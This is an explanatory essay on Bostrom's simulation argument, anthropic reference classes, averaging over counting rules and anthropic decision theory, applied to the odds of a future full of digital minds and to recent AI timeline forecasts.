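So far this is an empirical argument about what civilizations can do and choose to do. *Simulation Expectation* (Thomas 2021) quotes Bostrom's estimate that a planet-sized computer could, in one second, simulate every thought humans have ever had, using less than a millionth of its computing power. The argument also requires that computers can support conscious minds. When Caviola and Saad asked experts how likely this is to be possible in principle, the most common answer was 100%.

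A further step turns the fraction into a belief about oneself. Bostrom calls it a bland principle of indifference:

C(I live in a simulation | f_sim = x) = x.

This is a counting rule. It gives equal weight to everyone "with experiences like ours", so somebody has to decide who that includes.

The formula also assumes that civilizations have the same average number of people whether or not they run simulations. Suppose 99 civilizations each have 10¹⁵ people and never run a simulation, while one has 10¹¹ people and then runs 1,000 simulations of its history. The formula gives a simulated fraction of 91%, but a direct count gives about 0.1%, because the civilizations that run no simulations are much larger. Bostrom and Marcin Kulczycki published a correction to the argument in 2011.

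Bostrom doesn't claim to have shown that we live in a simulation. In *The Simulation Argument*, a reply to a critic, he wrote that we probably don't live in one. In *The Simulation Argument FAQ*, Bostrom (2025) gives a "substantial probability" that we do but declines to name a figure.

### A thousand copies of one decade

Suppose there is one unsimulated history, which has reached the present, and 1,000 simulations of only its last ten years. About 120 billion people have lived in the unsimulated history, and we assume they averaged 30 years each. About nine billion of them were alive at some time in the last ten years, and about eight billion at any one moment. Each simulation contains a copy of everyone alive in that decade, and the copies remember earlier years that they never lived through. For comparison, the last column of the table gives the results if the 1,000 simulations cover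 only today.

| What we count | Simulated share, last ten years | Simulated share, today only |
|---|---|---|
| Lives | 98.7% | 98.5% |
| Person-years | 96% | 0.6% |
| People who share our present evidence | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Distinct experiences of the present, if the copies are exact | Undefined | Undefined |

Short simulations add many people but little time, which is why the first two rows differ so much in the last column. In an earlier version of the paper, Thomas weights people by time and notes that this requires a way to measure time inside a simulation. Thomas suggests using the time that the simulated people experience, so a simulated decade would count as ten years even if the computer finished it in a second.

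Bostrom's argument should use the third row, because we know roughly when we seem to live. Suppose the 1,000 simulations covered ten years of ancient Rome instead, with 60 million people in each. A third of all lives would be simulated, but none of the simulated people would share our evidence, so we would have no reason to think we were among them.

In the last row, each distinct experience counts once, however many times it occurs. If the simulations copy history exactly, your present experience occurs 1,001 times but counts once, so you can't tell from the count whether you are simulated. If the simulations are identical to each other but differ slightly from the real history, one of the two versions of the present is simulated, so the simulated share is 50%. If every simulation is slightly different, the share is 99.9% again. It seems odd that small differences nobody would notice could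 matter this much, but counting exact copies separately also needs a justification.

*Applications of Algorithmic Probability to the Philosophy of Mind* (2014) proposes replacing the count of observers with algorithmic probability, which gives more weight to things that a short computer program can produce. Under such a rule, a thousand simulations need not count a thousand times as much as one history.

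Simulations may also leave most people out. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *How the Simulation Argument Dampens Future Fanaticism* (2016), Brian Tomasik quotes Robin Hanson's example of a single party simulated so that one person from the future can attend. If the guest walks out into the city, the computer can erase the party and create people in the street. A thousand such simulations would give partygoers a reason to suspect that they are simulated, but would give everyone else almost no reason to. Bostrom suggests that very famous or influential people may have an extra reason to think they are simulated, because simulators might find them more interesting.

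### How soon a simulation might end

Hanson argued in 2001 that if few simulations run through all of history, a simulated world is more likely to end soon than an unsimulated one. Tomasik adds that short simulations probably outnumber long ones, because a civilization can run many short ones with the resources needed for one long one.

Suppose that all 1,000 simulations of the last decade have reached the present. Of these, 900 will stop in one year, 90 in ten years and ten in 100 years. If you are in one of them, your expected time until shutdown is

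(900 × 1 + 90 × 10 + 10 × 100) ÷ 1,000 = 2.8 years,

and there is a 90% chance that you have only one year left. If simulations instead stop at a constant rate γ, the expected time left is 1/γ, and the chance of a shutdown within a given time follows the same formula that seemed to predict an end of time. There, γ was the growth rate of the multiverse. In both cases, the forecast comes from the share of observers whose experience stops soon.

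But a shutdown would have a cause, because someone would have to switch off the computer or stop paying for it. Survival is therefore evidence that you are not in a simulation. In the example, the chance that you are in the unsimulated history is 1 in 1,001 now. If the world still exists just after the first 900 simulations stop, that chance rises to 1 in 101. If the world survives, the chance rises to 1 in 11 after ten years and to certainty after 100 years.

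The 2.8-year figure also depends on assuming that every simulation covers the present. Suppose simulators divide their computing equally among three lengths, running 1,000 simulations of ten years, 100 of a hundred years and ten of a thousand years, with random starting dates. About 90% of the simulations are short, but a thousand-year simulation is 100 times as likely as a ten-year one to include any particular year. Each length therefore accounts for a third of the simulated people in a typical year. On average, these people are halfway through their simulations, so the expected time left is (5 + 50 + 500) ÷ 3, or 185 years.

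Even if most simulations are short, most simulated people might not face an early shutdown, unless simulators are especially interested in our time. Tomasik thinks they may be, since the period just before a civilization spreads into space determines much of what follows. His view is plausible, but it is a guess about the motives of unknown beings, and the forecast of an early shutdown depends heavily on it.

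In *The Termination Risks of Simulation Science*, Preston Greene considers two ways we might cause a shutdown: running ancestor simulations ourselves and testing whether our world is a simulation. A successful test would make our history differ from an unsimulated one, which might make the simulation useless to whoever runs it. Bostrom agrees that we should probably avoid such a test, but points out that thinking about the simulation argument doesn't carry this risk, because unsimulated people would think about it too.

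### If there may be no simulations

Kipping (2020), in *A Bayesian Approach to the Simulation Argument*, objects to popular claims that we almost certainly live in a simulation. Such claims count simulated worlds on the assumption that they exist. Kipping combines Bostrom's first two alternatives into one hypothesis, that nobody runs such simulations, and gives it the same starting probability as the hypothesis that somebody does. With N simulated worlds under the second hypothesis, the probability that ours is the real one is

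1/2 + 1/(2(N + 1)).

If N is 1,000, the chance that we live in a simulation is 49.95%. The chance stays below 50% however large N is, because a hypothesis without simulations has half of the probability.

Kipping is right that the number of simulated worlds can't settle whether there are any. But the 50% limit comes from starting with even odds. Someone who starts out 90% confident that simulations exist will end up almost 90% confident of living in one. Bostrom's argument doesn't say how to divide our confidence among its three alternatives, so Kipping's result doesn't conflict with it.

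Kipping also assumes that our existence is equally likely under both hypotheses. This amounts to the self-sampling assumption (SSA) with a narrow reference class. Other counting rules give different answers. In the example with 1,000 simulations of the last decade, suppose we start with even odds that the simulations exist and leave out future people.

| Counting rule | Chance that we live in a simulation |
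|---|---|
| SSA, only people with our present evidence | 49.95% |
| SSA, all humans up to now | 93% |
| SSA with SIA | 99.8% |

In the second row, only 7.5% of all humans have lived in the last ten years if there are no simulations, but about 99% of people seem to live in that decade if there are. Our date is therefore evidence for the simulations. The self-indication assumption (SIA) favours them even more strongly, because 1,001 times as many people would be in our position if they existed.

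Thomas argues that we can be confident of living in a simulation without being confident that most people do. We first suppose that we are unsimulated, then work out the expected ratio of simulated to unsimulated people in worlds broadly like ours. Thomas proves that, if these are the right people to compare ourselves with, the odds that we are simulated are at least this ratio.

In Thomas's example, an unsimulated person thinks there is a 90% chance of no simulated people and a 10% chance of 100 for every unsimulated one. The expected ratio is 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 100, or 10. We can compare three possibilities:

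- You are unsimulated and there are no simulations: weight 9.
- You are unsimulated and there are simulations: weight 1.
- You are simulated: weight 100, since simulated people outnumber unsimulated ones by 100 to 1 if there are simulations.

The odds that you are simulated are therefore 100 to 10, or 10 to 1, even though simulations seemed unlikely.

The result depends on what the 10% represents. In Thomas's example, it is the probability that simulations exist for someone who assumes that they are unsimulated. If it is instead the starting probability, before anyone asks whether they are simulated, SSA with the narrow class gives only a 9.9% chance of living in a simulation. But someone who then learned that they were unsimulated would have to lower the probability that simulations exist from 10% to about 0.1%, a conclusion that resembles the doomsday argument. Thomas's example avoids this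 conclusion and gives the same answer as SIA with a starting probability of 10%.

Kipping and Thomas also seem to disagree about what we should conclude if we start running such simulations ourselves. Kipping thinks this would make it very probable that we are simulated. Thomas replies that it needn't raise the odds, because most simulated worlds may contain no simulations. Suppose one real world runs 100 simulations, each of which runs 100 more, and the process stops there. Only 101 of the 10,101 worlds run any simulations. If you were already sure of this arrangement, Thomas would be right, because learning that your world was one of the 101 would lower your chance of being simulated from 99.99% to 99%. But if you had started with even odds between this arrangement and one in which nobody runs simulations, the same discovery would raise your chance from about 50% to 99%, as Kipping expects.

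Carroll draws a puzzle from the same arrangement in *Maybe We Do Not Live in a Simulation* (2016). If we most likely live at the lowest level, we probably can't create simulations like this, yet the argument assumes that civilizations like ours could. Kipping answers that people at the lowest level could still run detailed simulations without conscious inhabitants, and so might reasonably infer that better ones are possible.

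### Whether a simulated person could trust the argument

Our evidence about the power of future computers comes from the world we observe. If that world is a simulation, the laws of physics outside it might be different, so the simulation argument seems to undermine its own premises.

Bostrom replies that if we aren't in a simulation, our evidence about computing is sound, and at least one of the three alternatives follows. If we are in one, he says, the third alternative is true. This second claim doesn't follow if the third alternative means that almost everyone like us is simulated, because simulated people, including us, could be a small minority. The reply does support the weaker conclusion that we live in a simulation or at least one of the three alternatives is true.

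Boltzmann brains are a harder case than simulated people. Their memories are random, so a theory in which they dominate undermines the evidence for itself. A simulated person can have accurate memories of an orderly simulated world and make successful predictions about it. Even in the ten-year example, a simulated person's memories of earlier decades are copies of someone's real memories, so they still contain information about what happened. But simulated people lack reliable evidence about the world outside the simulation.

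Thomas avoids relying on such evidence by asking only what we should expect if we are unsimulated. But this creates a dilemma about whom to count. If we are unsimulated, we seem to know that the universe is vast and mostly lifeless. A simulator would probably create only the inhabited part and make the rest appear to exist. If we count only people whose universe really is vast, few simulated people qualify. If we also count people whose universe merely appears vast, our knowledge that our universe really is vast becomes evidence that we are unsimulated.

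One response is that our evidence consists only of how things appear. Thomas prefers to say that if appearances alone strongly suggest that we are simulated, perhaps we don't know that the universe is vast. Thomas admits having no compelling argument for this.

The argument also relies on the principle of indifference, which Adlam rejects. Adlam thinks that if the simulated people are exact copies of us, a high credence in being simulated is as reasonable as a low one. *Realism about the external world* describes a similar problem, in which scientists scan a sleeping person and copy them into a simulation. Physics can predict what each copy will experience, but no experiment that others can check will show which experience the person should expect before falling asleep.

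A natural reply is that if nobody with your experiences is simulated, you can be certain that you aren't, so if one in 1,000 is, you should still be nearly certain. Adlam answers that the certainty in the first case may come from knowing that a simulation couldn't produce your experiences, and that this reason disappears completely once one simulation produces them.

Adlam's objection weakens the conclusion that we probably live in a simulation, but it doesn't affect the claim that civilizations either rarely become posthuman, rarely run simulations, or create far more simulated people than unsimulated ones.

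### If the universe is infinite

An infinite universe may contain infinitely many simulated people and infinitely many unsimulated ones, in which case f_sim is undefined. Restricting the count to people who share our evidence doesn't help because, as *Anthropic reasoning in infinite worlds* points out, there may be infinitely many experiences exactly like ours under each hypothesis we want to compare. Thomas assumes a finite number of people for this reason.

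Bostrom proposes using the density of observations instead of their total number. You draw a sphere in spacetime, at the lowest level of reality, around the computer that runs our simulation, and find the fraction of observations inside it that are of a given kind. You then let the sphere grow without limit.

This rule is a cutoff, and like the cutoffs in cosmology it depends on a choice, in this case the frame of reference. The sphere has no definite boundary until we choose a frame, because in relativity the spacetime distance along a ray of light is zero however far the light travels.

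The proper-time cutoff shows how much the choice of cutoff can matter. Suppose our descendants simulate us a century from now. On Guth's figures, the cutoff gives events a century later about exp(3 × 10⁴⁶) times less weight. No number of simulations could make up for this, so almost all people with our evidence would be unsimulated. But almost all of them would be simulated if a civilization in a younger pocket universe simulates people who see a sky like ours. If that civilization arose even a billion years sooner, its simulations would get about exp(3 × 10⁵³) times as much weight as our real history.

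But cosmologists have rejected that cutoff. Under the scale-factor cutoff, a delay of a century makes almost no difference. If the 1,000 simulations ran 3.3 billion years from now, when space will have doubled in volume, they would count as about 500, and the simulated share would fall only from 99.9% to 99.8%. Bostrom's argument therefore still holds under at least one of the better measures, provided simulators don't wait too long.

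### What people infer about AI

The argument links forecasts about AI to the question of whether we are simulated. Bostrom notes that we would be less likely to be living in a simulation if we discovered a danger that destroys practically every advanced civilization, and more likely if humanity came close to technological maturity without any clear danger.

Tomasik applies the argument to the view that we should work mainly on the far future, because it could contain so many more minds than the present. Most simulations probably won't include that future, but many could include the near term. If we make the same choices as all our copies, helping others now helps them in many simulations, whereas efforts to shape the far future succeed only in the unsimulated world. Tomasik estimates the value of far-future work relative to near-term work as

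T × D ÷ (E/N + F).

Here T is how much more it matters to influence a given amount of experience in the far future than in the near term, and D is a discount for the difficulty of influencing the far future. E is the amount of experience in the near term, N is the amount in the far future, and F is the fraction of all future computation that goes into simulating planets at about our stage.

Tomasik uses 10⁴ for T, 10⁻³ for D and 10⁻⁶ for F, and suggests that E/N is perhaps less than 10⁻³⁰. If E/N is 10⁻³⁰, far-future work is 10³¹ times as valuable without simulations and still about ten million times as valuable with them. On these figures, the argument greatly reduces the advantage of far-future work but doesn't remove it. The figures are rough guesses, and F could be close to 1 or below 10⁻¹⁵.

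Tomasik gets the same formula from SSA as from considering all our copies together, but the two approaches differ if we are unsure whether simulations exist. Suppose there is a 1% chance that nobody runs any. Under SSA, far-future work is at least 10²⁹ times as valuable as near-term work, because there is at least a 1% chance that we are unsimulated and can affect the whole far future. If we consider all our copies, the ratio stays at about 10⁷, because near-term work does so much good in worlds with simulations. So the reduction Tomasik finds depends heavily on counting all our copies.

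Bostrom uses "anthropic capture" for the case where an AI with modest goals thinks it may be in a simulation, and so behaves in ways it expects the simulators to reward. *A testable framework for AI alignment* (2026) proposes using this by teaching AI agents that a "Higher-Level Optimizer" may be training them in a simulated world for work outside it. The paper acknowledges that belief in a simulation doesn't by itself produce good behaviour. Hanson, for instance, thinks such a belief gives people a reason to live for today, be more entertaining and care less about others. The proposal depends more on what an AI believes its simulators want than on how many simulated minds exist.

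Forum writers have used simulations to make more specific forecasts. In *[Crosspost] Anthropic Shadow Geopolitics*, akarlin (2025) counts observer-moments and reasons that civilizations with long futures remember or simulate their past, so we probably belong to one that survives. The essay infers that if advanced AI is also close and very dangerous, something must delay it, perhaps an AI-assisted biological attack or a war over Taiwan. A commenter replies that a five-year delay would add too few observers, and that the delay would have to last about 1,000 years. The essay also gives ordinary political reasons to fear a war, but counting observer-moments doesn't identify anything further that would cause one.

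*Our Reality* suggests that the simulator is a "paperclip maximizer", an AI that pursues a trivial goal at the expense of everything else. It argues that this would explain why we live so early, why we seem close to a transformation by AI, and why we see no aliens. But if we can choose the simulator's motives freely, we can make almost any observation seem likely, so this story's fit with what we see is weak evidence for it.

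## How much weight these arguments can bear in decisions about AI

Someone deciding whether to prepare for a world full of digital minds can't wait for philosophers to agree on a counting rule. Suppose again that 10¹² minds will ever exist without a digital transition and 10²⁰ with one. If the reference class includes all minds, the fact that we are early humans counts against a transition by a factor of 10⁸. Under several other rules, it doesn't count against one at all. The decision-maker could average over the rules or choose a policy without asking which observer they are.

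### Averaging over rules

Dorr and Arntzenius propose averaging for infinite worlds in which simple measures disagree. In their Uneven Road example, where houses are packed more closely west of a wall than east of it, the probability that you live in the west is 100/101 or 1/2, depending on whether you count outward by distance or by number of houses. Dorr and Arntzenius find 100/101 somewhat dogmatic, because living in the east doesn't seem like very strong evidence that the road isn't like this. They also can't see what general principle would support 1/2. They therefore take a weighted average:

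C(I am F | H) = w₁μ₁(F) + w₂μ₂(F) + …

Here C is your credence before any evidence, H is a detailed description of the world, and μ₁(F) is the probability, under the first measure, that you have property F. The weights w add up to 1, and simpler measures generally get more weight. If counting by distance gets a weight of 3/4, you should be about 87% confident that you live in the west.

Another option is to let people pick any simple measure, but Dorr and Arntzenius consider this too permissive. They imagine a plain of black, grey and white houses that ends at a cliff. The chance of living in a black house is 1/3 if you count along lines running towards the cliff, and 4/7 if you count along lines parallel to it. If the houses were arranged differently, one method could give almost 0 and the other almost 1. Anyone using a single method would then have to treat living in a house of one colour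 as overwhelming evidence that the plain isn't as described.

Averaging also explains why cosmologists could drop the proper-time cutoff without giving up eternal inflation. Under that cutoff, the sky we see would be almost impossible, so the cutoff contributes almost nothing to the average once we take the sky into account. The remaining measures determine what we should expect.

### How uncertainty about the rule limits the update

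Dorr and Arntzenius suggest a similar average over different definitions of an observer, which we can apply to the digital transition. Suppose you start with even odds of a transition, and give 10% weight to a wide reference class that includes all minds and 90% to a narrow one that includes only the 10¹¹ humans who live before the possible transition date.

The simplest method is to average the final credences. The probability of a transition is about 1 in 100 million with the wide class and 1/2 with the narrow one, so the average is 45%.

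The formula above works differently, because it averages the likelihoods, meaning the probability of your evidence under each rule, before you update. With the narrow class, your chance of being a particular early human is 1 in 10¹¹ in either future. With the wide class, it is 1 in 10¹² without a transition and 1 in 10²⁰ with one. The averages are

no transition: 0.9 × 10⁻¹¹ + 0.1 × 10⁻¹² = 9.1 × 10⁻¹²

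transition: 0.9 × 10⁻¹¹ + 0.1 × 10⁻²⁰ ≈ 9.0 × 10⁻¹²

and the probability of a transition is 9.0 ÷ (9.0 + 9.1), or 49.7%.

| Reference class and future | Starting weight | Weight after the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow class, no transition | 45% | 49.7% |
| Narrow class, transition | 45% | 49.7% |
| Wide class, no transition | 5% | 0.6% |
| Wide class, transition | 5% | About 1 in 18 billion |

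The evidence practically eliminates only the combination of the wide class with a transition, which had a weight of just 5% to begin with. Making the digital population larger can't change this. If the wide class has weight w, your being an early human counts against a transition by a factor of about

(1 − 0.9w) ÷ (1 − w),

which is never more than 1/(1 − w), however many digital minds there might be.

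| Weight of the wide class | Factor against a transition, averaging likelihoods | Probability of a transition, averaging likelihoods | Probability of a transition, averaging credences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.01 | 49.7% | 45% |
| 50% | 1.1 | 47.6% | 25% |
| 90% | 1.9 | 34% | 5% |
| 99% | 10.9 | 8% | 0.5% |
| 100% | 10⁸ | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 100 million |

A strong commitment to the wide class therefore still matters. But you would have to be certain of the wide class to within one part in a billion to keep even half of the original factor when averaging likelihoods.

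Averaging likelihoods may favour narrow classes too much, because a narrow class makes it certain that you have whatever its members share. Dorr and Arntzenius point out that if only five-toed bipeds count as observers, no evidence could make you doubt that you are one. They concede that simplicity alone can't exclude such classes. A class limited to humans before a certain date has a similar fault, which is a reason to give the wide class more than 10%. However, the self-indication assumption (SIA) and Neal's rule cancel the update without a narrow class. If they share the 90% instead, averaging the final credences still gives 45%.

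### Whether rules can be averaged

A natural objection is that a rule of reasoning isn't a hypothesis. You can be 10% confident that it will rain because it either will or won't, but it is unclear what it would mean for a reference class to be correct. Dorr and Arntzenius agree that it makes no sense to call a measure true or false. They take the weights to describe a reasonable person's starting credences, not confidence that a rule is true.

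This answer supports averaging likelihoods. A weighted average of probability functions is a probability function, so you can update it on new evidence in the usual way.

It doesn't support averaging final credences, which can make people almost impossible to convince. Suppose evidence favours a transition by a million to one. You become practically certain of a transition if you use the narrow class, but your credence is still only about 1% if you use the wide class, because the evidence doesn't overcome the factor of 10⁸ against a transition. If you keep 90% of the weight on the narrow class and 10% on the wide one, your average credence is only about 90%. If you average likelihoods instead, it rises to 99.9999%.

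The weights still need a justification. If Adlam is right that reason doesn't require indifference between observers, it may not require any particular weights either. *No, You Don't Need Self-Locating Evidence* argues instead that some of what people call self-locating evidence is ordinary probability, while the rest violates probability theory. If so, some of the rules in the average should get no weight. Averaging therefore shows that a factor of 10⁸ requires near-certainty about a disputed rule, but it doesn't produce an objective probability of a transition.

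### Choosing a policy instead of a probability

Armstrong (2011), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, avoids the disputed question of how likely you are to be one observer or another. In this theory, you choose the policy that would have the best results if everyone whose decision is linked to yours followed it, using only the probabilities that an outsider would give.

Suppose a machine tosses a fair coin. It creates one person if the coin lands heads, and two people in identical rooms if it lands tails. Each person can buy a coupon that pays £1 if the coin landed tails. Since the people are identical, they will all make the same choice, so if the coin landed tails, either both buy the coupon or neither does.

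If they want to maximise the total gain, a policy of paying £x for the coupon is worth

1/2 × 2(1 − x) + 1/2 × (−x) = 1 − 3x/2,

so they should pay up to 67p. If they want to maximise the average gain per person, the policy is worth

1/2 × (1 − x) + 1/2 × (−x) = 1/2 − x,

and they should pay no more than 50p. SIA gives tails a probability of 2/3, and the self-sampling assumption (SSA) gives it 1/2. People with different aims therefore bet as if they held different anthropic rules, even though they agree about the coin.

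| What the person wants | Highest price | Bets like a believer in |
|---|---|---|
| The largest total gain, or the most money for a shared cause | 67p | SIA |
| The largest average gain | 50p | SSA |
| Their own gain, identifying only with their own body | 67p | SIA |
| Their own gain, identifying with whoever exists if the coin lands heads | 50p | SSA |

Knowing a person's probabilities isn't enough to predict their bets, either. Someone who accepts SSA but maximises the total, counting the coupons both people buy after tails, will also pay up to 67p. Someone who accepts SIA and counts both purchases will pay up to 80p. At 75p, that person's group would lose an average of 12.5p per toss. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) studies the reverse problem of whether suitable self-locating beliefs can make causal decision theory, which considers only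 what your own act causes, recommend the policy that was best in advance.

In this approach, choosing a reference class means choosing whom to care about. If the people maximising the average also include eight outsiders in it, the highest price they will pay rises from 50p to 64p. With more outsiders, it approaches 67p.

Armstrong treats the doomsday argument the same way. Suppose humanity has an even chance of reaching 200 trillion people, and otherwise stops at 200 billion. You can choose between two £1 coupons, one that pays if humanity reaches the larger total and one that pays on an unrelated coin toss. If you care about average welfare, you should value the coin-toss coupon about 500 times as highly, because £1 raises the average more in a small population. You would then act as if you feared extinction while still believing that the chance of survival is 1/2. If you care about total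 welfare, you should value the coupons equally. Armstrong concludes that the doomsday argument gives us no extra reason to fear extinction. The presumptuous philosopher's huge bets likewise make sense only for someone who cares about the winnings of all the philosophers in the larger universe.

The same method applies to the digital transition. Suppose people alive today can buy a coupon that pays £1 if the transition happens, which has a chance of 1/2. The same number of people can buy it in either future, so those who care about the total should pay up to 50p. Those who care about the average over all minds should pay only about a millionth of a penny, because if the transition happens, a gain for people today hardly changes the average among 10²⁰ minds. This is the same factor of 10⁸ as before, but here it comes from a preference.

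Most important decisions about digital minds would affect those minds, however. Suppose each of the 10¹¹ early humans could give up one unit of welfare to improve the life of every digital mind by b units, if there are any. For someone who cares about the average, the expected change is about

1/2 × b − 1/2 × 0.1,

so the sacrifice is worthwhile if b is more than 0.1. We get the same threshold for someone who cares about the total and accepts the anthropic argument at full strength. They put the probability of a transition at 10⁻⁸, but 10²⁰ minds would benefit, so the expected gain is 10¹²b and the cost is 10¹¹. The huge population that makes a transition seem so improbable also makes it matter far more. Someone who cares about the total and keeps the probability at 1/2 would accept the sacrifice for a gain of only two billionths of a unit per digital mind.

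In *Anthropics without Reference Classes*, Tomasik similarly argues that we have a practical reason to act as if the universe is large, even if our evidence can't settle its size, because we would have more copies and could do more good in a larger universe. In a 2015 update, Tomasik judged most of the essay's earlier reasoning confused, and now recommends thinking of yourself as all your copies at once and using ordinary probabilities, as in anthropic decision theory.

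Armstrong doesn't claim that his decision theory is ideal. To use it, people who aren't identical need a reason to expect their choices to be linked and an agreed way to share the gains. He says it can handle some infinite populations, but anyone who cares about average welfare in an infinite universe would still need a measure to define the average. The theory also doesn't supply the starting probability of a transition, which has to come from evidence about AI.

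### What the record of AI progress shows

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports forecasts made in April and May 2026. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a commercial system that can outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming this happens, the median expert expected it by 2050 and gave a 25% chance of it by 2039. Superforecasters, people with strong records of forecasting other events, also gave 80%, with a median date of 2047.

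Recent experience suggests these dates may be too late. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Todd expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a very difficult mathematics test, by the end of 2026, and it reached 94% by September. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median respondent didn't expect AI to solve a major open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, until about 2054. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, and by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. But Todd notes that most forecasters were right to expect little effect on employment or total economic output by now.

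Forecasts for 2025 alone were more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* finds that the median forecast for FrontierMath was 40% and the actual score was 40.7%. Most of the other forecasts it checked were also fairly close, except on a cybersecurity test, where forecasters underestimated progress by 20 percentage points. But Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports a larger error on a programming test. The median expert expected a score of 33% by the end of 2030, and a model reached it soon after the survey closed.

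The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects much faster progress than the median expert. Its November *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that AI able to replace all of a company's human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed down, and gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. The main reason was an estimate by METR, which evaluates AI systems, that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because of AI's own contribution. Even in the most aggressive version of the group's model, the chance of such a large contribution by November had been less than 4%.

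The group has also overestimated the speed of progress. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as in *AI 2027*, the group's earlier scenario. They raised this to about 75% with more data. The latest forecast therefore deserves some caution, but the group's overall record is evidence that very capable AI will arrive sooner than most experts expected.

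These forecasts concern what AI can do, not whether it will be conscious. Caviola and Saad asked about consciousness directly, and the median respondent put the chance of digital minds existing by 2040 at 40%. Respondents gave only a 27.5% chance that digital minds would come before AGI, and they thought AGI would make digital minds more likely. If so, faster progress towards AGI should also bring forward the expected arrival of digital minds. But faster progress wouldn't settle whether the resulting systems are conscious, or whether their numbers would ever approach 10²⁰.

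### Combining forecasts with an anthropic factor

People who disagree about whether to count digital minds can still agree on how much a new test result matters, because Dorr and Arntzenius's formula for new evidence in finite populations doesn't use a reference class. For each hypothesis, you estimate what fraction of the observer-time spent with your present evidence would be spent with the new evidence. You then shift the odds between two hypotheses by the ratio of their fractions.

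The anthropic factor should enter the calculation only once, in the starting odds. If forecasters' probabilities already assume our place in history, as Thomas suggests such judgements usually do, the factor shouldn't enter at all.

Suppose that they don't, and that evidence about AI gives a 40% chance of a future with 10²⁰ conscious digital minds. If you average likelihoods and give the wide reference class a weight of 10%, the probability falls to 39.7%. A weight of 50% lowers it to 38%, and a weight of 90% lowers it to 26%. New evidence that is three times as likely if a transition is coming than if it isn't would raise the 40% to 67%. Fairly ordinary evidence about AI can therefore outweigh the anthropic factor unless you are nearly certain of the wide class.

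The factor applies only to futures with vast numbers of conscious digital minds, so it doesn't lower the chance that AI will automate AI research in 2027. Lifland and colleagues call for a pause or substantial slowdown because they think companies are not on track to align such systems. Whether they are right depends on how AI systems behave and what companies and governments do, not on the choice of reference class.
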